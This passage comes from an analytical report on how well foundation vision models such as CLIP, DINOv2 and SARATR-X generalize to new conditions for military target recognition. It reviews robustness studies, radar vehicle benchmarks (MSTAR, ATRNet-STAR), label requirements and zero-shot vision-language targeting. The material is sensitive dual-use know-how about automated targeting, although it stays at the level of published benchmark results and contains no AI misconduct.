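A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, identified a gap in this experiment. The researchers estimated that at least 6.4% of the images left after deleting the lookalikes, or about 12 million, were drawings, paintings or similar, so CLIP could have learned how drawings work from a sketch of a cat and applied this to a sketch of a dog. They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand, used most of these to train a classifier that separates photographs from such renditions, and assembled 57 million images that were almost all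 photographs. CLIP trained on these alone did much worse on drawings. They concluded that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of success on unfamiliar kinds of data.

The claim by Khlaaf and colleagues called for this sort of test, in which researchers named the missing condition before they trained the model. The result supports a moderate version of that claim. Training on photographs carried over to drawings to some degree, so saying that neural networks cannot do anything outside their training distribution is too strong. But much of CLIP's apparent skill came from drawings in its training data.

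For many uses, it does not matter whether a model generalizes to new conditions or has already been trained on them. A unit that needs to find trucks in snow can use either kind of model. The difference matters for a new sensor or an unseen decoy, which web data are unlikely to cover. OpenAI's announcement page, *CLIP*, gave an early example of poor performance on images that the pretraining data did not cover. The zero-shot model correctly classified only 88% of handwritten digits in a standard set on which people score 99.75%.

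CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models have trained on much more data. But to repeat the photographs-only experiment, researchers must be able to search and filter the training data. They can do this with LAION, but not with a private collection such as the Instagram images used to train DINOv3.

### Rare objects

Even when the web includes an object, it may not include it often enough. Udandarao and colleagues studied this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often the objects and scenes in standard tests occurred in four pretraining sets, the largest of which was LAION-400M, and compared the counts with how well the resulting models handled each concept. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

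$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

Here $n$ is the number of pretraining examples of the concept. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the data by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenfold increase adds 10 points. A model that recognizes a missile launcher 50% of the time after seeing 200 pictures would need 2,000 to reach 60% and 200,000 to reach 80%. The web may have 200,000 pictures of a common army truck, but it certainly doesn't have that many of a launcher that has appeared only in two parades.

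Part of the data objection therefore still holds. Pretraining spares developers the labeling, but it still requires many photographs of the object, posted with useful text. The problem is worst when targeting requires fine distinctions between vehicles. OpenAI acknowledged that zero-shot CLIP was weak at telling apart car models or aircraft variants.

The finding applies to zero-shot use, however. A developer with even a few dozen labeled pictures of the launcher can fine-tune the model instead of waiting for more to appear on the web.

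### Image quality, weather and darkness

CLIP's large gains on images that people had collected or drawn do not extend to every kind of change in the images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP with ordinary ImageNet models on a wider range of shifts. CLIP was more robust to natural shifts, as Radford and colleagues had found, but generally no more robust to the other kinds.

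The weakness appears to have persisted after CLIP. A good feature extractor should produce almost the same list of numbers, or features, for a picture and a slightly altered copy. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how much these features differ and found that industry-scale models have limited robustness to common alterations, which hurts performance on the tasks that developers build on them. A fairly simple remedy, fine-tuning a model to give the altered copy the same features as the original, made it more robust without making it less useful. However, developers have to decide which alterations to train on, so the remedy is for problems they already know about.

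Pretrained features look best when the scene itself changes. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained driving programs in a photorealistic simulator under one set of conditions, a rural road on a dry summer day with other cars. They then changed the scene, season, weather, time of day and type of road user, one at a time and in combination. Some programs learned everything from the driving images, while others used frozen features from a foundation model and learned only how to steer and accelerate.

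| Driving program | Average success in changed conditions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no pretraining | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer (a newer network design), no pretraining | 57.2% | about 17 ms |
| Transformer on DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer on CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | about 2,355 ms |

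Moving from country to city or from day to night caused the largest losses, about 31% each, while moderate rain caused a loss of about 7%. Mallak and Maalouf report that when three conditions changed at once, every program without pretrained features fell below 50%, while those with pretrained features stayed above 85%.

This is the clearest recent evidence for the defenders, since it covers the kinds of change that a move between theaters brings. The point about drawings also applies here. The training data for DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 surely included cities and night scenes, so the study shows that conditions can be new to the driving program even when the models that supply its features were trained on them. The system with the best result was also slow, taking 2.4 seconds per decision. A car moving at 50 km/h travels about 33 meters in that time. The same delay would be a problem for a drone.

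Developers without a foundation model could improve robustness by adding training drives, but a smaller number of drives in well-chosen hard conditions could have the same effect. Training in several environments instead of one raised success in unfamiliar urban settings from 60.6% to 70.1%, with a small loss in the original conditions.

### How fine-tuning can reduce robustness

Zero-shot models have the advantage that they cannot have learned the quirks of a task's dataset, because they have not trained on it. To test the effect of such training, OpenAI fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and by 5.8 on ImageNetV2, the test set most like it, but fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches.

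Those losses are small next to CLIP's lead over ResNet-101. CLIP's effective robustness fell much further, because the higher ImageNet score also raised the accuracy that the line predicts, and Radford and colleagues concluded that full supervision removed most of the benefit. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) was more favorable, finding that fine-tuned CLIP models were less robust than zero-shot ones but still clearly more robust than models trained only on ImageNet. A military user should care most about accuracy in the new conditions, which fine-tuning lowered by a few points without undoing the benefit of pretraining.

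Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two reasons a fine-tuned model may fail on new data. It may extrapolate poorly to images unlike any in its fine-tuning data, or it may have learned a pattern from biased fine-tuning data that does not hold elsewhere. Pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias.

If every tank in the fine-tuning images is on sand and every truck is on a road, a model can get every label right from the ground alone. Good pretrained features describe both the vehicle and the ground, and the labels are consistent with using either. The model may therefore label a tank on a road as a truck, even though tanks and roads both appeared in the fine-tuning images.

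To check this on real photographs, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from shifted ones, and used it to estimate which shifted pictures could plausibly have come from ImageNet. Pretrained models had a large advantage on the pictures that could not have come from ImageNet, but little on those that could. The team also found that fine-tuning on a very small but unbiased dataset can produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied but biased one. In the tank example, a few hundred pictures of both vehicles on both surfaces might produce a more robust model than many thousands in which vehicle and surface always go together. This could help armies with few labeled pictures, provided they know which biases to look for.

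Newer methods of adaptation still show the trade-off. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, left CLIP frozen and trained a small added network, an adapter, on four labeled ImageNet pictures per category. He also averaged the outputs of six adapters trained with different settings. For the largest CLIP model, the results were:

| Test images | Zero-shot | One adapter (average of six) | Six adapters combined |
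|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.5% | 77.5% | 78.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.9% | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 75.3% | 76.5% |

Single adapters raised accuracy on familiar photographs and lowered it on the three most unusual sets. Combining adapters recovered part of the loss. The pattern was similar for DINOv2, a later model pretrained without captions. A developer can also reduce an adapter's influence on the final features, which gives up some of the gain on familiar images to protect performance on unfamiliar ones. Choosing the right setting requires labeled images from the new conditions, which an army is likely to lack.

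### Satellite images from other years and regions

FMoW-WILDS is the closest civilian counterpart to a change of theater. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published this test in 2021 as part of a collection called *WILDS*. The model classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from 2002 to 2012 and is tested on images from 2016 and 2017. The test measures both average accuracy and accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. Building styles and the amount of training data vary by region.

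The benchmark's standard model scored about 60% on held-out images from the training years. It averaged 53% on the later images and scored 32% in Africa, the worst region. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the same data and averaged the weights from several runs. The resulting model scored about 70% on average and 48% in the worst region.

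| Model | Average accuracy, later years | Worst region | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 53% | 32% | 21 points |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 70% | 48% | 22 points |

These results weaken the transfer objection, but it still holds. CLIP's accuracy in its worst region was about one and a half times the standard model's, but the gap between average and worst-region accuracy hardly changed. A commander in that region would still have a model that is wrong more often than right, despite its much higher average accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of larger pretraining, because the CLIP model was also a larger and newer network, and the standard model had itself been pretrained on ImageNet.

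### A few examples of a very different kind of image

If a new theater brings images unlike anything in pretraining, a handful of labeled examples may or may not be enough. Brahma and Biswas (2025), in *Multiple Stochastic Prompt Tuning for Few-shot Adaptation under Extreme Domain Shift*, tested this on four sets of specialized images. They kept CLIP's own weights frozen and trained short strings of numbers, called prompts, that they added to its text and image inputs. Each class got two text prompts instead of one, because pictures of the same class can look quite different. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of image:

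| Type of image | 1 example per class | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of land cover | 77.9% | 85.9% | 93.6% |
| Plant diseases | 50.3% | 79.7% | 91.7% |
| Skin lesions | 34.4% | 40.9% | 60.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 17.1% | 18.7% | 14.8% |

For the satellite images, which have ten classes, 160 labels were enough to reach 94%, as the defenders predict. For the X-rays, increasing the number of labels sixteenfold made no difference. The X-ray set has seven classes, so blind guessing would score about 14%, and all seven methods that Brahma and Biswas compared did about as badly. They attribute this to the size of the shift and note that X-rays are grayscale. X-rays are also hard for untrained people to read, so the difficulty of the task may have contributed as much to the failure as the unfamiliar sensor did. Still, the result is a reason not to quote a single figure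 for how many labels a foundation model needs.

With so few examples, how they are divided among the classes matters. In one trial, Brahma and Biswas gave the classes unequal numbers of examples, between one and eight. Accuracy on skin lesions was 16.7%, half of what the same method achieved with exactly one example per class. Military data would nearly always be unequal, with many pictures of ordinary trucks and very few of a new launcher.

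People and CLIP learn differently from a few examples. Radford and colleagues asked five people to identify 37 breeds of cat and dog. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 76% after they saw one picture of each breed, and almost all of the improvement came on pictures they had been unsure about. CLIP scored 93.5% on the same test without any examples. But on ImageNet, a classifier trained on CLIP's features needed sixteen labeled pictures per category to match CLIP's accuracy with none. This method did not combine CLIP's prior knowledge with the new labels well. Better adaptation methods, including those from 2025, have narrowed this gap but have not closed it for every kind of image.

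### Predicting accuracy without labels

An army about to enter a new theater would like to know how accurate its model will be there before anyone has labeled images from it. For narrow models, the line that Taori and colleagues drew can be used to forecast this from standard accuracy alone. But drawing the line requires labeled images from the new setting, and pretrained models depart from it. For CLIP on ObjectNet, the forecast would have been about 33%, but the actual accuracy was 72%.

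Choosing between models is easier. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) ranked six foundation models by how well they would detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a hospital whose images none of the models had seen in pretraining. Labels were available from other hospitals, but the ranking used none from the new one.

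Their method groups the new images by the probability of pneumonia that a model assigns them. It treats every image in one group as healthy, adds labeled pneumonia cases from the old hospital, and trains a small classifier on the mixture. It then treats the same group as all pneumonia, adds healthy cases, and trains a second classifier. If the group contains only one class, one classifier will do much better than the other on labeled images from the old hospital, whereas a mixed group will produce two classifiers that perform about equally. A model ranks higher if it sorts the new images into purer groups.

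Larrea and colleagues compared the resulting order with the true one by Spearman's rank correlation:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. A perfect match gives 1. With six models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking gives 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. The method scored 0.943 from all three source hospitals when the models had a small classifier trained on the old labels. When the models were used zero-shot, the scores ranged from 0.714 to 0.943.

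Ranking the models by their accuracy at the old hospital worked about as well as the new method when thousands of labeled images were available to measure that accuracy, but the new method was better when labels were scarce. With 100 labeled test images from one of the sources, its average correlation was 0.911, against 0.749 for the accuracy ranking. Having few labels is closer to the military's situation, although one disease and one target hospital are a narrow basis for conclusions about other tasks.

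A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. Larrea and colleagues call estimating accuracy on unlabeled data an open problem. A force could use their method to pick the best of six detectors and still not know whether that detector will be right 90% of the time or 50%. A commander who needs 80% certainty before a strike would have to get labeled images from the new theater to find out whether the detector can provide it.

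## Experiments on radar images of vehicles

Radar is a hard test of the claim that broad pretraining carries over to new conditions, because the web contains few radar images. Researchers can run this test openly with public collections of labeled radar images, including some of tanks.

### Why photographs teach little about radar

A synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes from different positions into one picture. Target-recognition software usually keeps only the strength of the echo, which gives a grayscale image. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), these images can be noisy, low in resolution and geometrically distorted, and only an experienced viewer can tell similar ones apart.

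A photograph of a tank shows its outline, surfaces and colors, while a radar image shows a cluster of bright points where metal faces and corners reflect the pulse back to the radar, next to a dark shadow where the pulse did not reach. Different points are bright when the pulse arrives from another direction or at a steeper angle. Trees and buildings can hide a vehicle or, because of how radar measures distance, appear on top of it.

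Radar images also have a grainy noise called speckle, which multiplies the signal. The recorded brightness of a pixel is $x = s\,n$, where $s$ is the true strength of the echo and $n$ is a random number that averages 1. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, show why this causes trouble for a model that learns by reconstructing hidden patches. Its penalty is the squared difference between its guess and the recorded pixel, so even a perfect guess of $s$ has an expected penalty of

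$$E[(s - s\,n)^2] = s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(n)$$

A pixel ten times as bright as another has a hundred times the unavoidable penalty. Metal vehicles are among the brightest things in a radar image, so the training signal is noisiest in the pixels that show the target.

SARATR-X, a radar foundation model from China's National University of Defense Technology, reduces this problem by predicting edges instead of brightness. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SARATR-X*, calculated edges from the average brightness $M_1$ and $M_2$ on opposite sides of a point:

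$$G = \log\frac{M_1}{M_2}$$

Averaging smooths out some of the speckle, and doubling the brightness on both sides leaves $G$ unchanged. The test covered 25 types of vehicle, ship and aircraft, with five labeled images of each. A simple classifier was right 76.0% of the time when the model had learned to predict edges, and 64.9% when the model had learned to predict pixels.

They also compared sources of pretraining data, using the same network and pixel prediction throughout. Pretraining on about 187,000 radar images alone gave 64.9%, while pretraining on about seven times as many photographs alone gave 53.0%. Photographs followed by radar images gave 71.5%. Pretraining on photographs evidently helps, perhaps because the network learns about edges and shapes, but it is a poor substitute for pretraining on images from the sensor itself.

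### Two collections of vehicles

The standard collection of radar images, MSTAR, dates from a US military program of the 1990s and shows ten military vehicles on grass. In its usual test, a network trains on images taken from 17° above the horizontal and then classifies others taken from 15°. Networks now score about 99%. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, and introduces a larger and harder collection to replace it.

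For ATRNet-STAR, a drone carried a radar over 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, counted 97,375 distinct images in the public release. The collection's usual figure of 194,324 counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems. Liu and colleagues divided the images in several ways, so that each test changes one main condition:

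| Test | Labeled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Matched conditions | A random 70% of the collection | The other 30% |
| New frequency band | 9.6 GHz | 14.6 GHz |
| New polarization (orientation of the radar wave) | One setting | Three other settings |
| Steeper view | 15° above the horizontal | 30°, 45° and 60° |
| New directions | One sixth of the circle around the vehicle | The other five sixths |
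| New backgrounds | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland |

The matched test is very easy because images of one vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates, as Shaya points out, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The radar also recorded vehicles in four polarizations, and the split can put images of the same vehicle in different polarizations into both sets.

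### Sixteen feature extractors on ten tasks

Inkawhich, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, conducted the most thorough study of foundation models on these data, testing 16 feature extractors on the same ten tasks. Six are the tests in the table above, and a seventh adds MSTAR's ten military vehicles to the 40 civilian types. Two more use MSTAR alone, one with a small change of viewing angle and the other with a larger one. The last, SAMPLE, uses synthetic images for training and real images for testing.

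He began by leaving every extractor's weights unchanged and adding only a nearest-neighbor classifier. These are the averages over the ten tasks for nine of the extractors:

| Feature extractor | Weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labeled photographs | 24 million | 26.8% |
| DINOv2, web photographs | 86 million | 29.5% |
| DINOv3, satellite photographs | 304 million | 25.6% |
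| DINOv3, web photographs | 304 million | 30.8% |
| Largest DINOv3, web photographs | 6.7 billion | 34.4% |
| SARATR-X, photographs then radar | 66 million | 43.2% |
| SAR-SimCLR, radar | 11 million | 60.3% |
| p1: DINOv2 with further training on 110,000 radar images | 86 million | 61.6% |
| p3: as p1, plus unlabeled ATRNet-STAR images | 86 million | 79.6% |

Among the models trained on photographs, size made little difference. The largest DINOv3 has 78 times as many weights as the DINOv2 model but scored only five points higher. Training on satellite photographs worked less well than training on web photographs, even though satellite photographs, like the radar images, show the ground from above. Inkawhich suggests that models learn about scenes from satellite photographs and about objects from web photographs.

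The p1 model is good evidence for the defenders of foundation models. Inkawhich continued DINOv2's self-supervised training on unlabeled radar images, which doubled its average accuracy. Six of the nine training datasets show ships, and the two vehicle datasets are simulated. The training evidently carried over to real vehicles on land, since accuracy on the MSTAR test with the larger change of angle rose from 52.4% to 86.4%.

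SARATR-X did much worse than p1 even though it was pretrained on more radar images. Inkawhich attributes this to how SARATR-X was trained, since models that learn by reconstructing hidden patches are known to work poorly as fixed feature extractors. The small SAR-SimCLR model, which learned by comparing altered versions of the same image, nearly matched p1.

### Five ways of adapting the models

Most developers would train at least part of the system on labeled images from the task. Inkawhich therefore compared five methods on four of the models, including a multi-layer probe, which is a linear probe with a second layer. The averages over the ten tasks were:

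| Model | Nearest neighbor | Linear probe | Multi-layer probe | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 29.5% | 36.6% | 47.5% | 71.7% | 70.5% |
| SARATR-X | 43.2% | 42.7% | 56.8% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| p1 | 61.6% | 54.7% | 63.8% | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| p3 | 79.6% | 75.3% | 80.8% | 84.0% | 79.1% |

The ordinary DINOv2 model trailed p1 by 32 points with a nearest-neighbor classifier but came within two points of it with LoRA. Its features were nearly useless for radar before fine-tuning, but the network adapted well once it had labels. It is unclear how much of this success came from pretraining on photographs, because Inkawhich did not train the same network from scratch for comparison.

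Full fine-tuning damaged p3, but the matched test did not reveal this. Under matched conditions, LoRA scored 99.4% and full fine-tuning 99.5%. On new directions, LoRA scored 66.0% and full fine-tuning 43.7%, and on new backgrounds they scored 47.6% and 33.9%. OpenAI's experiments with CLIP had shown a similar but smaller effect. A developer who chose by matched score would have picked full fine-tuning, which scored 22 points lower than LoRA on new directions.

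### New bands, angles and backgrounds

LoRA gave the best results under most of the changed conditions. The table shows how each of three DINOv2 models did with it:

| Test | DINOv2 (photographs only) | p1 (with other radar images) | p3 (with unlabeled benchmark images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched conditions | 98.6% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| New frequency band | 95.2% | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| New polarization | 87.7% | 84.5% | 95.5% |
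| New directions | 34.8% | 36.6% | 66.0% |
| Steeper view | 45.6% | 44.1% | 63.8% |
| New backgrounds | 23.0% | 27.1% | 47.6% |

Whether a model is brittle depends on what changes. A new frequency band lowered p3's score by less than two points, while new backgrounds lowered it by 52. The two bands are fairly close in frequency, so this result is weak evidence about a radar that works at a much lower frequency.

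The p1 and p3 columns also show where the robustness came from. After LoRA, pretraining on 110,000 radar images from other sources raised scores by four points on new backgrounds and two on new directions, but slightly lowered the others. Almost all of p3's advantage came from the benchmark's own 68,091 unlabeled images.

In an appendix, Inkawhich defends testing p3 on this benchmark by distinguishing inductive from transductive learning. The aim of inductive learning is a rule that works on any future image, so testers must keep the test images out of training completely. In transductive learning, the aim is to get the best answers for one particular set of images, and a developer may use those images, without labels, to prepare the model. p3's matched test is still inductive, because Inkawhich used only the training portion of that split. But the other ATRNet-STAR tests divide the same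 collection differently. The matched training set is a random 70% of the collection, so p3's pretraining data probably included roughly 70% of the images in each of those tests.

A model can therefore achieve 47.6% in a city if its developers already have unlabeled radar images of the same vehicles there. For an army that arrives without such images, 27.1% is the better guide. Even an army that has them would have messier data than the benchmark, in which every image is a small crop around a vehicle of one of the 40 types. Real surveillance images would show mostly empty ground, and a person or a program would have to find the vehicles first.

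In *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, a successor from China, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also continued DINOv2's training, but on more radar images, 367,285 in total. They added a penalty that pushes the model to give each spot in an image the same features after software alters its brightness and speckle. With LoRA, the model scored 77.2% on new directions and 71.3% on steeper views, 11 and 7 points better than p3. It scored 48.3% on new backgrounds, less than one point better than p3, and only 35.0% in woodland.

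Wu and colleagues write that they excluded test images from pretraining. But their pretraining data include all 68,091 images in the matched training set, which overlap with the other tests as they did for p3. Their results are therefore comparable with p3's, not p1's.

A fairer way to judge radar pretraining is to compare models that perform equally well under matched conditions, as researchers did with CLIP and ResNet-101. Liu and colleagues' original baselines include two such models, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained on photographs, which scored 96.0% under matched conditions, and SARATR-X, which scored 96.4%. On new backgrounds, ConvNeXt scored 16.5% and SARATR-X 19.5%. The scores were 21.1% and 26.4% on new directions, and 43.1% and 39.9% on steeper views. SARATR-X had no consistent advantage, and its largest lead was 5.3 points, compared with CLIP's 40 on unusual photographs.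 This may be because its pretraining set was about two thousand times smaller than CLIP's and much less varied.

On new backgrounds, a specialized network did better than either of them. HDANet, which some of the same researchers designed for radar, learns to outline the vehicle as well as classify it. It scored 33.6%, compared with 27.1% for p1, although it scored only 89.1% under matched conditions. Inkawhich averaged accuracy over vehicle types, while Liu and colleagues averaged it over images, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they don't support the idea that a foundation model is automatically more accurate in a new place.

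Differences in training can also reverse the ranking of two models. When Shaya repeated the new-background test, ConvNeXt scored 22.8% and SARATR-X 16.8%. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) calls the field highly fragmented and argues for assessing its models systematically. Li, Song and colleagues' SARATR-X-v2 reached 98.4% on the matched test with 50 types, but a matched score is weak evidence of how a model will perform with a new direction or background.

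### How many labels a radar model needs

To test the data objection, Inkawhich gave the models between 10 and 500 labeled images of each of the 40 vehicle types. He repeated each experiment with ten random selections of images and always tested under matched conditions. With LoRA, the average accuracy was:

| Labels per type | DINOv2 | SARATR-X | p1 | p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.8% | 13.2% | 22.1% | 51.7% |
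| 25 | 25.3% | 23.3% | 34.2% | 65.4% |
| 50 | 39.7% | 35.2% | 45.5% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 61.5% | 52.1% | 60.5% | 82.7% |
| 250 | 82.7% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 91.6% |
| 500 | 91.8% | 88.2% | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| All (about 1,700) | 98.8% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

Pretraining on other radar images helped most when labels were very scarce. With 10 labels per type, p1 was seven points ahead of the ordinary DINOv2 model, but with 100 per type the lead had disappeared. Both needed about 250 labels per type, or 10,000 in all, to reach roughly 80%. The p3 model passed 80% with 100 per type, or 4,000 in all.

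These results support only part of the claim that foundation models need tens or hundreds of labels per class. Hundreds were enough for 80 or 90% accuracy, but with a few tens p1 was wrong more often than right. Inkawhich did not include a narrow model, so the experiment does not show how many labels pretraining saved. It also does not test learning from few labels when conditions change, since the test images came from the same collection as the labeled ones.

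LoRA helped little when labels were scarce. With 10 labels per type, p1 scored 19.9% with a nearest-neighbor classifier, 21.6% with a multi-layer probe and 22.1% with LoRA. With 500 labels per type, the scores were 66.0%, 72.5% and 90.1%. A unit with only about 10 labels per type would therefore lose little if it could not retrain the network in the field.

Li and colleagues had reported that SARATR-X did far better on MSTAR, reaching 85.2% with one label per vehicle and 95.9% with five. The best earlier method that used no unlabeled images had reached 49.3% with one. The gap between 96% with five labels per vehicle on MSTAR and 13% with ten on ATRNet-STAR cannot be explained by MSTAR having only ten classes, which makes guessing easier. Li and colleagues also pretrained SARATR-X on unlabeled MSTAR images, excluding the test images.

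They also tested five labels under changed conditions, with four vehicles to choose from. Accuracy was 98.9% when the viewing angle changed, but 78.3% when the vehicles had a different configuration and 82.8% when they were a different version. For targeting, the two lower figures matter more than the 95.9%, because crews modify their vehicles and armies field several versions of the same tank.

### Recognizing the ground instead of the vehicle

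MSTAR scores may be high partly because a network can identify a vehicle from the rest of the image. To check this, Shaya blanked out the vehicles, retrained networks on what remained and tested whether they could identify the missing vehicle. On MSTAR he removed the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. ConvNeXt still correctly identified which of the ten vehicles was missing 73.3% of the time, and SARATR-X 79.2% of the time.

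Earlier researchers had found the same weakness in MSTAR, and ATRNet-STAR has it too, despite its five kinds of scene. A likely reason is that each vehicle stood in one spot for many images, so the surrounding ground identifies it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time and cost kept them from moving the vehicles often. Shaya's results for ATRNet-STAR were:

| What the image shows | ConvNeXt, matched | ConvNeXt, new backgrounds | SARATR-X, matched | SARATR-X, new backgrounds |
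|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90.8% | 22.8% | 91.3% | 16.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 6.9% | 67.5% | 6.0% |
| Vehicle only | 87.3% | 30.8% | not reported | 26.1% |

Guessing would give 2.5% accuracy. In new places, removing the background raised accuracy by eight or nine percentage points, so the background had been misleading both networks, much like labeling a tank as a truck because it is on a road. The remaining loss must have other causes, such as trees and buildings that hide part of the vehicle or overlap it. Even the "vehicle only" images contain some ground, because the typical vehicle fills about a third of the square that Shaya left visible.

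Radar pretraining made this problem slightly worse. SARATR-X and ConvNeXt had almost the same accuracy on complete images, but SARATR-X was four to six points more accurate at naming the vehicle when it was missing from the image. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden patches of radar images teaches a model the texture of terrain, though he has not tested this. This explanation may not apply to p1 and p3, which use a different training method.

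### Missing angles and missing vehicles

In the Air Force test that Major General Simpson described, the program's view of its targets changed from oblique to almost overhead. Shaya measured how such a change affected ConvNeXt's accuracy, using 230 training images of each vehicle type. Accuracy averaged 57% when the closest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% when it was 30° away, and 26% when it was 45° away.

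Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. At a gap of 15°, networks trained on one, two or three angles all scored between 56% and 58% on average. A developer with few radar images would do better to collect them close to the angle at which the model will work, even though the civilian studies suggested that varied data are more useful than additional data of the same kind. Shaya did not test whether this holds with much more data.

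He also simulated an army that has radar images of most vehicles from every angle it needs, but is missing some angles for a few. Thirty types had training images from both 15° and 60° above the horizontal, while the other ten had images only from 15°. The network's accuracy on 60° images of those ten was 9.0%, much worse than the 22.4% when no type had training images from 60°.

The network assigned 89.5% of the images of the ten incomplete types to one of the other thirty, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned that any vehicle seen from a steep angle must be one of the thirty. Filling most of the gaps in a collection can therefore make the remaining gaps more dangerous, and those gaps are likely to involve an opponent's newest vehicles. Shaya calls the mistakes confident but reports only which vehicles the network predicted, not its confidence scores.

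He proposes a safeguard that doesn't require a better model. The radar's angle is known for every image, so software can compare it with the closest angle in the training images of each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would work for viewing angle, but there is no similarly simple way to measure how different a city street is from bare soil.

### What staged collections leave untested

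Researchers chose and parked the vehicles in both collections and knew what each one was. This made the labels reliable but removed many of the difficulties of war. For ATRNet-STAR, Liu and colleagues kept the vehicles apart, so its images show no crowded car parks or tightly spaced columns. They collected most of the images at night, in light wind and without rain or snow. They also left out vehicles that were too hidden for annotators to label, although such vehicles are common in woodland and cities.

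The drone flew at 120 to 400 meters, and its radar resolved details of 12 to 15 centimeters. Liu and colleagues did not test other resolutions or satellite images, so the results may not carry over to coarser satellite radar. All the vehicles the drone imaged are civilian. MSTAR includes tanks and other military vehicles, but most of its public images come from one grassy site.

Neither collection covers moving vehicles, which can blur or shift in a radar image. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* also leaves moving targets and radar video to separate reviews, because the physics is different. It lists changes of pose, moving parts and electronic jamming among the conditions a usable system must withstand, but ATRNet-STAR has no tests for the last two.

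Most of these experiments also leave out the hardest part of a search, finding the vehicle, because they use images already cropped around it. But Liu and colleagues tested detectors that had to both locate and identify the vehicle. SARATR-X's mean average precision, which combines both steps, fell from 95.5% under matched conditions to 20.4% on new backgrounds.

In the classification tests, every vehicle belongs to a type in the training data, and most types have similar numbers of images. In war, a radar would mostly record civilian vehicles and would sometimes record a type that no one had labeled. The benchmark also has no human baseline. An experienced analyst might also lose accuracy when trees overlap a truck, so the results don't show how much of the models' loss comes from brittleness and how much from the difficulty of the task.

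## General models tested on military images without task-specific training

All of the radar experiments gave the models at least some labeled examples. When an opponent fields a new vehicle, an army may have none. With a vision-language model, a user can describe the vehicle in words instead. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) gives the example of medic trucks parked among nearly identical ordinary trucks. The user describes the difference and the software searches for it. This suits armed forces that are short of labels, as van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues point out in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025). But CLIP, a vision-language model, learned mainly from high-quality internet pictures, which may prepare it poorly for smoke, rain and half-hidden vehicles.

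### Naming vehicles at a distance

*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe et al., 2025), a study from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, split target recognition between two models. A detector called YOLO-World drew boxes around objects, and a vision-language model such as GPT-4o named what was in each box. Vision-language models of that generation could name many objects but were poor at locating them. The detector was poor at naming objects but could draw a box around a tank even when it could not identify it, so the team gave it a single search word, "vehicle".

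The main military test used 2,595 images of eight types of vehicle, taken from 1,000 to 5,000 meters away. The team used several prompts to ask the model for the vehicle's type. The simplest let the model answer freely, and another had it choose from a list containing the correct types and the option "novel". The team also tried both prompts with an instruction to describe the vehicle's features first and reason from them to a name.

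| Model | 1,000 m, free answer | 1,000 m, list | 1,000 m, list and reasoning | 2,000 m, list and reasoning | 3,000–5,000 m, list and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 69.3% | 73.6% | 73.5% | 36.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.8% | 67.7% | 73.7% | 70.4% | 32.8% |
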